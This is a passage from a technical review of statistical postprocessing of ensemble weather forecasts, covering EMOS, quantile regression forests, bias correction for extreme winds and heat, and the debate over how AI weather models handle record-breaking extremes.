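*Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) traces the errors of these ensembles to wrong conditions at the start of the run and at the edges of the modelled area, and to faults in the model, which can only approximate processes smaller than its grid cells. Runs of the same model share its faults, so if the model makes showers too light, the whole ensemble is biased. The spread of the runs also reflects only the uncertainties that the designers chose to vary, so the weather falls outside the ensemble's range too often.

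Rainfall forecasts have a further problem because a model forecasts the average over a grid box, while a gauge measures rain at one point. When the box average is 10 mm, gauges inside it may collect anything from 0 to 50 mm.

In a December 2024 memo from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, *Does a multivariate approach enhance univariate grid-to-point post-processed rainfall forecasts?*, Pillosu, Hewson and colleagues compared a year of forecasts, from December 2021 to November 2022, with about 10,000 gauge readings for each 12-hour period, mostly from Europe. When the raw ensemble gave an 80% chance of at least 0.2 mm on the first day, that much rain fell only 50% of the time. When it gave a 2% chance of at least 50 mm, that much fell 5% of the time. One would expect an ensemble with too little spread to give high probabilities that are too high and low ones that are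 too low.

### How ensemble model output statistics works

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) turns the ensemble's runs into one smooth probability distribution. The analyst picks a type of distribution and uses past forecasts and outcomes to estimate how its centre and width depend on the runs.

A normal distribution is often adequate for temperature. Suppose a service wants the chance that the temperature will exceed 30°C on each of two days. The runs average 28°C with a standard deviation of 1°C on the first day, and 26°C with a standard deviation of 2°C on the second. On both days 30°C is two standard deviations above the average, so the raw chance is about 2%. If past records show that the temperature is on average 1°C above the runs and that its standard deviation is 1°C larger than theirs, the corrected averages are 29°C and 27°C and the corrected standard deviations are 2°C and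 3°C. The chances become 31% and 16%.

Both days started at 2%, so EMOS did more than relabel the probabilities. It can therefore change discrimination even if it uses only the ensemble's temperatures.

Rainfall needs a different distribution because it is often zero, never negative and occasionally very large. Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, chose a skewed one that can have a long upper tail, and counted all the probability below zero as "no rain". Its centre *m* and width *s* were

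*m* = α₀ + α₁ × (average of the runs) + α₂ × (share of runs with no rain)

*s* = β₀ + β₁ × (average difference between two runs)

He estimated these coefficients, and another for the shape of the tail, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This score, for which lower is better, is the Brier score for exceeding a threshold, added up over all possible thresholds, so it covers the whole distribution.

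Each day, Scheuerer started from the previous day's coefficients and moved them one step towards the values with the best CRPS over the past 30 days. Stopping after one step gave slightly better forecasts than searching for the best fit, which partly reflected chance patterns in those 30 days. The forecast chance of more than 10 mm is the share of the distribution above 10 mm.

### How quantile regression forests work

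A quantile regression forest doesn't assume any type of distribution. It finds past occasions that resemble the present one and uses the rain that fell on them:

1. Draw a random sample of past occasions, each with its predictors (such as forecast rain, wind and humidity) and the rain that fell.
2. Pick some of the predictors at random, and find the cut, such as wind above or below 30 km/h, that gives two groups with the least variation in rainfall inside them.
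3. Split each group again in the same way until a stopping rule applies. The result is one tree.
4. Grow many trees from different random samples.
5. For a new forecast, follow the cuts in each tree to a final group, and pool the past rainfall in those groups.

If occasions with more than 15 mm have 3% of the weight in the pooled groups, the forecast chance of more than 15 mm is 3%.

A forest can use dozens of predictors and can capture interactions that nobody specified in advance, such as humidity mattering only in light winds. But it assigns zero probability to rainfall above the largest amount in its record. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* by fitting a long-tailed distribution to the forest's output.

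### Correcting each place separately

*Calibrating ensemble reliability whilst preserving spatial structure* (Flowerdew, 2014) provides the most direct test of whether added information explains better discrimination. Flowerdew corrected three 15-day ensembles, from ECMWF, the UK Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). The forecasts covered Europe from April 2010 to March 2012, in 12-hour steps and 1,532 grid boxes.

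His method recalibrates the forecasts for each grid box. For each of several rainfall amounts, such as 8 mm, it sorts past forecasts into five groups by raw probability. It then replaces a new raw probability with how often rainfall exceeded that amount in similar past cases. It includes as many surrounding grid boxes as necessary to get at least 200 cases in each group.

The correction removed nearly all the miscalibration for rain, temperature and wind. In most cases it also preserved or improved resolution, even though relabelling probabilities cannot raise resolution. Flowerdew suspected that the improvement came from using different corrections in different places. When he averaged the past cases over the whole area, so that every place had the same correction, much of the improvement for rain disappeared.

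This is good evidence that the improvement came from knowing the location. But as with the separate snow corrections for mountains and coast, the gain comes mainly from differences between places and does little to help people in any one place tell wet days from other days.

Flowerdew avoided another source of apparent skill by defining events relative to the climate of each place and time of year. If the event is "more than 15 mm" everywhere, forecasters get credit for knowing that mountains are wetter than plains. Scheuerer, Taillardat and colleagues, and ECMWF all used fixed amounts, so some of the discrimination they report may come from such differences in climate.

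For the rarest events, which happened only once or twice per grid box in the two years, the correction again removed most of the miscalibration. Resolution generally improved, most clearly for extreme heat and strong winds, but it fell for extreme cold, where there was little miscalibration to remove except at the shortest range. Correcting forecasts of sea-level pressure, which the models already forecast very well, also slightly reduced resolution at long range.

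Such losses are unsurprising because each correction is based on little data. With 200 independent cases, the standard error of an estimated probability is about a fifth of the true value for an event with a 10% chance, and about 70% of it for an event with a 1% chance. When forecasts are already well calibrated, errors of that size can easily outweigh the benefit of correcting them. Flowerdew did not calculate confidence intervals, but relied on the similarity of the results across ensembles, variables and forecast ranges.

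He also found that calibrating the forecast for every grid box does not guarantee calibrated forecasts of the total rain over an area, which flood forecasters need for a river basin. His method keeps the runs in their original order at each place, so the wettest run stays the wettest. When he instead assigned the corrected amounts to runs at random, the probabilities for single boxes did not change, but those for averages over nine boxes became much worse than the uncorrected ones.

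### Using the forecasts for neighbouring places

Scheuerer's German study used neighbouring forecasts as predictors. The forecasts came from the German weather service's 20-run ensemble, with a 2.8 km grid. He compared them with rainfall between 12:00 and 18:00 UTC at about 1,130 gauges throughout 2011.

Using only the forecasts for each gauge's own location, EMOS improved the CRPS by 5.4% over the raw ensemble. Extended logistic regression improved it by 5.2%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Extended logistic regression was better calibrated, while EMOS had better resolution.

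Scheuerer then replaced the forecast at each location with a weighted average of forecasts up to 60 km away, giving nearer points more weight. A model may predict a shower correctly but put it in the wrong valley, in which case the right amount appears in the forecast for a nearby location. He also added a measure of how much the forecast rain varied over that area. These changes raised the improvement in CRPS to 7.2%, and allowing for the effect of terrain on annual rainfall raised it to 7.6%.

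The version with neighbours and terrain had better calibration and resolution than the version without them, as one would expect if the neighbours supply information missing from the local forecast.

Scheuerer offered another explanation. Many corrections improve calibration by pulling forecasts towards the base rate, which can reduce resolution. Averaging over neighbours already makes the forecasts less extreme, so the correction needs to pull them less. This could explain the result only if the pull differed between cases with the same raw probability, because a uniform pull would relabel the forecasts without changing their resolution.

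His results do not show which explanation is right. The evidence is weakest for heavy rain, where the confidence intervals are wide. At 1,075 of the 1,136 gauges, more than 15 mm fell in the six hours on less than 1% of days.

### Adding other weather variables

Taillardat and colleagues corrected forecasts of six-hour rainfall, made 51 hours ahead by the 35-run ensemble of Météo-France, the French weather service, at 87 stations from 2012 to 2015. Their EMOS models used four predictors, all of them rain forecasts, while their forests could use about 60, including humidity, wind, cloud and atmospheric instability.

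| Method | CRPS | Change from raw ensemble | Average position of the observed rain in the forecast distribution (ideal 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.469 | | 0.416 |
| Analogs, best version | 0.525 | 11.8% worse | 0.506 |
| EMOS, best version | 0.422 | 10.0% better | 0.499 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.421 | 10.3% better | 0.501 |
| Gradient forest with fitted tail | 0.413 | 12.1% better | 0.515 |

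The last column shows where the observed rain fell in the forecast distribution on average, from 0 (always at the bottom) to 1 (always at the top). The raw ensemble's value of 0.416 is below 0.5, which means its forecasts were too wet on average. A gradient forest is a variant that splits the data to separate high rainfall from low rather than to reduce variation around the average.

EMOS and the forests corrected the bias and improved the overall score by around 10%. But when Taillardat and colleagues compared ROC curves for rain of more than 0.2 mm, none of the corrected forecasts did better than the raw ensemble, so the forests' extra predictors had not helped them distinguish wet periods from dry ones.

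The analog method, which uses past days with similar weather, was almost perfectly calibrated by this measure, but it discriminated so poorly that its overall score was worse than that of the biased raw ensemble. Taillardat and colleagues think a four-year record may be too short to contain close matches.

ECMWF's 2024 comparison better isolates the effect of extra variables because it tested two versions of the same method. The method, ecPoint, turns each run's forecast for a grid box into 100 possible gauge readings, using past forecast errors relative to the amount forecast. The one-variable version uses the same distribution of errors everywhere. The several-variable version, which ECMWF has used operationally since 2019, first sorts forecasts into weather types by wind speed, instability, solar radiation, terrain roughness and the share of rain from showers. This lets it spread the readings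 widely in showery weather and keep them close to the forecast in steady rain.

ECMWF reports that the several-variable version improved both calibration and discrimination. It was the best calibrated of the three forecasts, although the one-variable version matched it for 0.2 mm beyond four days. For 50 mm in 12 hours, the one-variable version overstated low probabilities by about a factor of two, and its calibration was worse than the raw ensemble's for the first week.

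The post-processed forecasts discriminated better than the raw ensemble, but the AUC did not differ significantly between the versions with and without the extra variables at 0.2, 10 or 50 mm. For 50 mm on the first day, the AUC was 0.85 with the extra variables and 0.86 without them.

The 2017 and 2024 results therefore both show that extra variables can leave discrimination unchanged. One likely reason is that the weather model had already used its humidity, wind and instability to calculate the rain, so adding them to the correction provided little new information about where rain would fall. They could still indicate how reliable the forecast amount was, which would explain why they improved ECMWF's calibration.

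The explanation is better understood as a limit on relabelling probabilities, which cannot improve their ranking. Adding variables may or may not improve it, and counting a variable as "information" only when the AUC rises would make the explanation circular.

### Heavy rain and the smallest probability an ensemble can give

The largest gain in discrimination came from a correction that used no additional variables. For 50 mm on the first day, the raw ensemble's AUC was 0.62, and ECMWF's one-variable correction raised it to 0.86. The same correction raised the AUC by only about 5% for 10 mm and made no significant difference for 0.2 mm. The French results were similar, with no improvement for 0.2 mm but some for 15 mm.

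The pattern arises partly because an ensemble can give only a limited number of probabilities. ECMWF's has 51 runs, so the lowest probability above zero is about 2%. If no run reaches 50 mm, the forecast is 0%, whether the wettest run has 45 mm or 1 mm. An AUC of 0.62 implies that at least one run reached 50 mm for only about a quarter of the heavy falls. For the rest, the raw ensemble gave a probability of 0%, as it would for a dry day.

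The one-variable correction uses the amount of rain each run forecasts. If a run forecasts 30 mm for a grid box, some of the 100 possible gauge readings will exceed 50 mm, whereas almost none will if it forecasts 1 mm. The correction can therefore rank occasions that had all been tied at a probability of zero.

ECMWF also fitted smooth ROC curves to estimate how well each system would discriminate with an unlimited number of runs. The differences between the three forecasts were then very small, which suggests that more runs might achieve much of the gain from post-processing. But ECMWF doubts the estimate for the raw ensemble, because a model with an 18 km grid cannot produce the heaviest local rainfall no matter how many times it is run.

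The same limit can make a good correction look harmful. For the wettest 1% of periods, Flowerdew had to lower probabilities that were too high. In some cases, the only run above the threshold fell below it after the correction, so the forecast probability became zero. This slightly reduced the AUC for the Met Office and NCEP ensembles at ranges of about four to nine days. Such losses are one reason Vannitsem and colleagues warn that calibration sometimes reduces resolution. For some other variables, Flowerdew reduced the losses by spreading the corrected distribution over four copies of the ensemble, which allowed smaller probabilities.

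ECMWF's one-variable version, by contrast, overstated the chance of heavy rain, so more of its forecasts stayed above the lowest probability it could give. This may be why its AUC was as high as that of the better-calibrated version.

Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, compared two neural networks that forecast strong winds and heavy hourly rain one to six hours ahead at stations in south-eastern France, using data from 2016 to 2018. They gave both networks the same predictors and basic design, but trained the first only on whether a threshold was passed. They trained the second to predict the distribution of wind speeds or rainfall amounts, from which they calculated the chance of passing the threshold. The second network's advantage grew as the events became rarer.

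They explain this with a simplified model in which the weather follows a normal distribution and the predictors shift its centre. If the width of such a distribution is known, a standard calculation shows how much a yes-or-no record reveals about its centre compared with a record of the amounts:

| How often the threshold is passed | Information in a yes-or-no record, as a share of that in the amounts |
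|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 64% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

For an event with a 1% chance, it would take about 14 times as many yes-or-no outcomes to learn as much as from measured amounts, because a yes-or-no record counts a near miss the same as a calm day. The advantage of measured amounts depends on rare events being the upper end of the same distribution as ordinary weather. If the heaviest storms have different causes, amounts recorded on ordinary days will be much less informative about them. Baggio and Muzy found the expected pattern for both wind and rain, although neither exactly fits the assumptions of their simplified model.

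### AI weather models

AI weather models learn from past data how the atmosphere changes, instead of solving physical equations. Like physical models, they have systematic errors, and their forecasts tend to be too smooth. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, tested whether corrections designed for physical models also work on AI models.

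Researchers used the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's existing correction system, with its settings unchanged, to post-process forecasts from AIFS, an ECMWF AI model that gives a single forecast rather than an ensemble. They checked forecasts of temperature, dew point (a measure of humidity) and wind speed up to ten days ahead at 569 Australian weather stations from April to July 2024.

The system first corrects the bias at each grid point, using the previous 30 days, and then turns the single forecast into probabilities. A forecast of 29°C would normally mean a 0% chance of exceeding 30°C, but the system gives an intermediate probability that depends on how close the forecast is to the threshold. After some smoothing, it applies Flowerdew's recalibration with all grid points pooled together. Based on Flowerdew's evidence, this pooled step should improve resolution only slightly, so any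 gain would have to come mainly from the earlier steps, which use amounts and locations.

The corrections reduced the squared error of AIFS about as much as they did for ECMWF's physical models. In some cases, the reduction was as large as the gain from shortening the forecast range by a few days. The corrected AIFS probabilities were also about as well calibrated as those from the physical models.

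Adding AIFS to a combination of two physical forecasts significantly improved the CRPS overall, even when AIFS was less accurate than one of them. Similarly, Flowerdew found in 2014 that a combination of his three physical-model ensembles was almost never worse than the best one. Both results are consistent with another model adding information, but a combination can also score better because the models' errors partly cancel.

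More predictors did not necessarily help AI models either. Trotta and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which Bülte and colleagues corrected forecasts from another AI model, Pangu-Weather. A neural network that could use additional predictors did not significantly outperform a simpler method related to isotonic regression.

Trotta and colleagues did not report resolution or AUC, so their results cannot show whether the corrected AI forecasts discriminated better. They checked calibration only at thresholds near the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, none of which marks a rare event, and the four months they studied did not include an Australian summer.

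## How bias correction behaves when errors are large

Bias correction removes a systematic error from a forecast value, such as a model's tendency to make winds too light on average. Analysts estimate the error from past cases, nearly all of which are ordinary weather. A correction that works on a typical day may therefore be off by several metres per second in a storm.

### Constant and forecast-dependent corrections

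Suppose that when a model forecasts a wind of *x* m/s, the observed wind averages 1.2*x* − 1 m/s. If the forecasts average 10 m/s, the observed wind averages 11 m/s, so a constant correction adds the mean error of 1 m/s to every forecast.

| Forecast (m/s) | Average wind that follows | Forecast after constant correction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 too high |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | none |
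| 20 | 23 | 21 | 2 too low |
| 30 | 35 | 31 | 4 too low |

The constant correction removes the entire error at 10 m/s but only a fifth of the error at 30 m/s. At 5 m/s it introduces an error where there was none. The average error is now zero, so anyone who checked only the average would miss these errors.

A forecast-dependent correction replaces the forecast *x* with *a* + *bx*, and analysts estimate *a* and *b* by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. Here *a* = −1 and *b* = 1.2 would be right at every wind speed.

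Neither correction changes the order of these forecasts, so discrimination stays the same, but the choice of correction matters to people who take the forecast at face value. If a port closes whenever it expects winds of at least 33 m/s, it should close when the uncorrected forecast is 30 m/s, because the wind will average 35 m/s. The constant correction raises that forecast only to 31 m/s, so the port stays open.

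### An experiment with a simplified atmosphere

In *A comparison of ensemble post-processing methods for extreme events*, Williams, Ferro and Kwasniok (2015) measured how much the choice of correction matters for rare events. They used the Lorenz 1996 model, a set of equations that imitates some features of the atmosphere, because real weather records contain too few extremes for a precise answer. The model's eight slow variables represent large-scale features such as the jet stream, and its 256 fast variables represent local features such as showers.

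The full equations represented the real weather. The forecasting model included only the slow variables and approximated the effect of the fast ones with a formula, much as real weather models approximate processes smaller than their grid cells. Each forecast was an ensemble of 24 runs.

Williams and his co-authors defined an event as one slow variable falling below a threshold. The three thresholds were the variable's median and the levels it falls below 2% and 1% of the time. They fitted each correction to samples of 100, 300 or 1,000 past cases, using 500 separate samples of each size, and tested every fit on the same 190,000 new cases. The 1% event happened about 1,900 times in the test cases, compared with 51 tornadoes in Finley's data.

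They compared three corrections:

- The constant correction adds the same amount to every run.
- The linear correction shifts all the runs together, by an amount that depends on the ensemble mean. If the mean was *m*, it becomes *a* + *bm*.
- The rescaled correction does the same and also widens or narrows the spread of the runs.

They combined each correction with EMOS, using a normal distribution, and with two "dressing" methods (Bayesian model averaging and best member dressing), which put a small bell curve around each corrected run and average the curves. For comparison, they also tried logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the event directly from the ensemble.

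Williams (2016), in *Statistical methods for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, gives the Brier scores in full. For Bayesian model averaging with 1,000 training cases, at the longest range, they correspond to these Brier skill scores relative to the base rate:

| | Below the median | Lowest 2% | Lowest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Constant correction | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
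| Linear correction | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Linear correction with rescaling | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

For the common event, the constant correction worked as well as the linear one. For the 1% event, the raw ensemble had almost no skill and the constant correction hardly helped, but the linear correction raised the skill score to 0.29. EMOS and best member dressing gave nearly the same results, so the type of correction mattered much more than the method that used it.

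The improvement came almost entirely from better calibration. After the constant correction, the probabilities of very low values were much too high, which suggests that outcomes were usually less extreme than the model's very low forecasts. The linear correction cut the miscalibration for the 1% event by 96% but barely changed resolution. The constant correction left the forecasts of that event about a quarter more miscalibrated than those of the raw ensemble, although their overall score was slightly better.

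More flexible corrections sometimes performed worse than simpler ones. At the shortest range, the linear correction was slightly worse than the constant one for the 1% event because it overcorrected. At the longest range, rescaling more than doubled EMOS's miscalibration for that event and lowered its skill score from 0.29 to 0.26.

Logistic regression had the most trouble. It learns only from whether the event happened, and a sample of 1,000 cases contains the 1% event only about ten times. At the shortest range, the version with two predictors scored worse for the 1% event than the raw ensemble. Its results also worsened markedly with smaller samples. The other methods were fairly insensitive to sample size, probably because they learn from measured amounts, which Baggio and Muzy found to be an advantage.

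The experiment gives precise results, but it makes every method look better than it should because the Lorenz equations never change, so past cases are always a fair guide to new ones. The size of the gain also depends on how much the model's error varies with its forecast, which differs among real models.

### Bias given the forecast and bias given the outcome

These corrections estimate the average outcome that follows a given forecast value. After a disaster, people usually start from the outcome and ask what the forecast had been. The two comparisons can give different results, even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

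Suppose outcomes are measured in standard deviations from their average, so they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The forecasts are calibrated, which here means that the average outcome after a forecast of *x* is *x*. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.8, and both follow normal distributions.

The standard deviation of calibrated forecasts equals this correlation, so their variance is 0.8² = 0.64. Each outcome is the forecast plus an unpredictable error with a variance of 0.36. An outcome of 3 usually combines a high forecast with a large positive error. On average, the forecast accounts for 64% of the outcome, so the forecasts issued before outcomes of 3 average 1.92.

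Outcomes after a forecast of 1.92 average 1.92, so there is no bias to correct. A reviewer who looked only at the extreme cases would still conclude that the forecasts were more than a third too low.

Dividing every forecast by 0.64 would close the apparent gap, because the forecasts before outcomes of 3 would then average 3. The stretched forecasts have a variance of 1.5625 and a covariance of 1 with the outcomes, so their mean squared error is 1.5625 + 1 − 2 = 0.56, up from 0.36. They also give false alarms, since the outcomes that follow a forecast of 3 now average 1.92.

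A calibrated forecast can be well below the extreme that follows and still give a useful warning if it includes a probability. When the forecast is 1.92, the chance of an outcome above 3 is 3.6%. That is about 27 times the base rate of 0.13%, and it justifies any protection that costs less than 3.6% of the loss it would prevent.

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds*, show the same problem in real forecasts. They used EMOS to correct two-day wind forecasts for 124 British stations, fitting one version in the usual way and another with extra weight on cases when the observed wind was high. On test cases with winds above the local 90th percentile, the weighted version's CRPS was 26.3% better than the usual version's. But across all test cases, its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed that level was 18% worse, because it predicted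 strong winds far too often. Scoring forecasts only on observed extremes rewards such exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

Forecasts that fall short before extremes can still be biased. In the earlier wind example, winds average 35 m/s after a forecast of 30 m/s, so those forecasts are too low. One has to group the cases by forecast to tell whether a shortfall is a bias.

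### Why the correction is least certain for extremes

Grouping by forecast requires enough extreme forecasts to form a group, and there are seldom many. A regression line fills the gap by borrowing from ordinary cases, but its uncertainty grows with distance from them. If *n* past forecasts have mean *m* and variance *v*, and outcomes scatter around the line with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the corrected forecast at *x* is approximately

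*s* × √(1/*n* + (*x* − *m*)² / (*nv*))

Suppose we fit a regression line to the observed winds for 100 past forecasts. The forecasts have a mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 5 m/s, and the observed winds scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 m/s. The line's standard error is then 0.3 m/s for a forecast of 10 m/s but 1.2 m/s for a forecast of 30 m/s.

The linear correction is still the better choice here, since the constant correction would be 4 m/s too low at 30 m/s. But if the true slope were 1.02 instead of 1.2, the constant correction would be only 0.4 m/s too low, and the linear one would usually be off by more. A forecast-dependent correction is better than a constant one when the error changes a lot with the forecast or when there are many past cases.

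The figure of 1.2 m/s also assumes that the line stays straight. A forecast of 30 m/s is four standard deviations above the mean, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain no forecast close to it. If the model errs in severe storms for reasons that don't apply on ordinary days, the line could be very inaccurate there even though its standard error is small. Williams raises this possibility for his own corrections, which gave every training case equal weight and so were fitted mainly to common values.

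Larger data sets help less than you would expect from their size. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) fits its corrections to 23,513 wind measurements from 47 Dutch stations. Only 1% of them, about 235, exceeded 15.4 m/s. A single storm can affect the whole country, so these could have come from as few as five days.

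The Dutch winters also differed, with the strongest 1% of winds exceeding 16.3 m/s in the 2015–16 season but only 13.3 m/s in the next. An analyst with only the calmer season's data would have seen very few winds as strong as those that mattered most in the stormier one.

A longer data record is more likely to span changes in the forecast model or the climate. When weather services upgrade their models, the bias can change, and a warming climate brings temperatures that the older records don't contain.

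In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) describe a correction that went too far. They fitted EMOS to the ECMWF ensemble's temperature forecasts for 2018 and 2019, applied it to those for 2022, and compared the number of heat records implied by the forecast probabilities with the number that occurred. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Three days ahead, the raw ensemble implied about a third too few records, and the corrected forecasts about 39% too many.

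Wessel and his co-authors suspect that the upper tail of the normal distribution is too heavy for record temperatures. The correction still improved the Brier score for records by 14%, but users who needed an accurate probability of a record would have received an overestimate instead of an underestimate.

### Giving strong winds more weight

If ordinary cases dominate the fit, one remedy is to give strong winds more weight. The weighted CRPS does this by giving errors in the forecast probabilities more weight at high wind speeds. It applies the same weights to every case, whether or not a storm followed, so it remains a proper score.

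Wessel and colleagues (2024) fitted EMOS, a statistical method for correcting ensemble forecasts, using a scoring rule that counted only errors at wind speeds above a threshold. Forecasts of extreme winds improved, but forecasts of ordinary winds got worse. They call this a body-tail trade-off.

A straight-line correction cannot be right at all wind speeds if the bias starts only above a certain speed. Suppose forecasts up to 15 m/s are right on average, but above that the wind exceeds the forecast by an average of half the amount over 15. A forecast of 25 m/s is then followed by an average wind of 30 m/s. The line 1.5*x* − 7.5 is right at 15 and 25 m/s, but it changes a forecast of 5 m/s to zero. A line that is right at 5 and 15 m/s leaves the 25 m/s forecast 5 m/s too low.

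Hakvoort and colleagues tried to reduce the drawback by tuning the weights. They started from a single model run, made 48 hours ahead on a 2.5 km grid, and compared linear EMOS with convolutional neural networks. The networks can make nonlinear corrections, and they also used the pattern of forecast winds around each station. Earlier networks of this kind had improved forecasts of light and moderate winds, but for extreme winds they typically did worse than linear methods or even the base rate.

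The weights consisted of a constant plus an S-shaped curve that rose with wind speed. A search algorithm chose the constant and the curve's position and steepness. It scored each choice by how well the resulting forecasts did at both low and high wind speeds, on data left out of the fitting.

Even after tuning, improving the linear models' forecasts of extreme winds made their forecasts of ordinary winds clearly worse. The best neural networks improved forecasts of extremes without making other forecasts significantly worse. The type of distribution made no significant difference, although Hakvoort and his co-authors had expected heavier-tailed distributions to suit extremes better.

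These results suggest that much of the trade-off comes from the rigidity of linear corrections. But the evidence is limited, because the test data covered only seven winter months between November 2018 and November 2019, and the tests could have missed a small loss at ordinary speeds. The best weights also differed between models, so a weather service would have to repeat the tuning for its own model.

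Wessel and colleagues suggest two simpler compromises for linear models. A service can fit the correction to a mixture of the ordinary and weighted scores, or fit one correction to each score and average their forecasts. Either way, the service can choose how much accuracy on ordinary days to give up for better storm forecasts.

### AI weather models and record-breaking events

Since August 2025, a dispute about AI weather models has centred on whether forecasts are too mild before extremes and whether that is a fault. It began with a preprint by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, which *Science Advances* published in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

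Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. All four give a single forecast rather than an ensemble. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that grid cell and calendar month in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which the AI models were trained. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, but a single event often set records in neighbouring cells.

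Across all weather conditions, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. But for record-breaking events, HRES had the smallest errors at nearly every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The results for 2018 were similar.

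Zhang and his co-authors concluded that the AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. Another co-author, Erich Fischer, told Carbon Brief that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing those models too quickly (*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

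#### Whether the AI models were only forecasting the average

Wessel and colleagues object in their 2026 study that the comparison was unfair. Developers train such AI models to minimise squared error, so the models forecast the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES gives one possible outcome. In the standardised example, outcomes exceed 3 about once in 740 occasions, but calibrated forecasts of the average exceed 3 only about once in 11,000. Good forecasts of the average would therefore include too few records and be too mild before observed records.

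This explains the number of forecast records better than it explains HRES's smaller errors. If a single run were drawn at random from the calibrated forecast distribution in the same example, its departure from the forecast average would be unrelated to the weather's departure from it, so the runs before outcomes of 3 would also average 1.92. Their mean squared error would be 1.76, compared with 1.40 for the forecast average, so an ordinary single run should do worse than the average on observed extremes.

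HRES must have had some other advantage. Wessel and his co-authors found that it forecast higher temperatures than the ECMWF ensemble mean before more than 80% of heat records, whereas an ordinary run would have done so about half the time. Its finer grid may have helped, or it may simply have forecast high temperatures more often.

Zhang and his co-authors had also anticipated part of the objection. They repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record. HRES still did better, although a calibrated forecast of the average should normally beat a single run on that test. They then varied how high a forecast had to be to count as a warning. For any share of records caught, HRES's warnings were correct more often than GraphCast's, which suggests that HRES discriminated better as well.

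#### Whether the AI models lacked information

Later comparisons reached the opposite result on discrimination. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated each model's forecasts with a form of isotonic regression, then scored them on record-breaking events. GraphCast did better than HRES for every variable, type of record and forecast range. These scores measure how well the forecasts could do after an ideal correction, but a weather service with few past record-breaking events may be unable to find that correction.

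*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how far the conclusion depends on the score. Zhang also led the original study. The paper compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, with HRES on records in 2022, using the same observations for all four.

HRES tended to do best on scores that covered only the cases in which a record occurred. The AI models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms.

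One of the scores that favoured the AI models penalises a false alarm more than a missed record. If the forecast is 2°C below the record and the outcome is 2°C above it, the penalty is 4, but if the forecast is 2°C above and the outcome 2°C below, the penalty is 12. The score therefore favours forecasters who rarely predict records. Counting only the cases where a record was observed has the opposite effect and favours those who predict records often.

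Biegert and his co-authors split the scores into their components and found that the differences came mainly from miscalibration rather than discrimination. If that is right, the AI models' forecasts contain about as much information about coming records as HRES forecasts do, and a forecast-dependent correction could remove much of the shortfall. This finding conflicts with the 2020 comparison of warnings, which used different years and checked the main AI forecasts and HRES against different data.

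#### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI models that produce ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with the ECMWF ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. This avoided the problem of comparing an average with a single run. The table gives their results for heat records. The first two columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

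| | Improvement in Brier score over the raw ECMWF ensemble | Records observed for each record forecast (ideal 1) | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF ensemble | | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble with EMOS | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Both AI ensembles forecast about the right number of records, and both beat the physical ensemble even after EMOS had corrected its forecasts. *Beyond the record* (2026) also evaluates probabilistic AI forecasts and disputes the claim that AI generally fails on events beyond historical extremes.

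The size of the advantage depends on what counts as a record. Wessel and his co-authors took the old records from ERA5 but checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analyses, which are its estimates of the weather at the start of each HRES forecast. The analyses contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Some of the records may therefore reflect differences between the two data sets, such as how well each represents mountains. The AI models had also learned to reproduce the analyses.

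When checked against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent test. Against these, WeatherNext2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. These advantages are smaller than in the main comparison.

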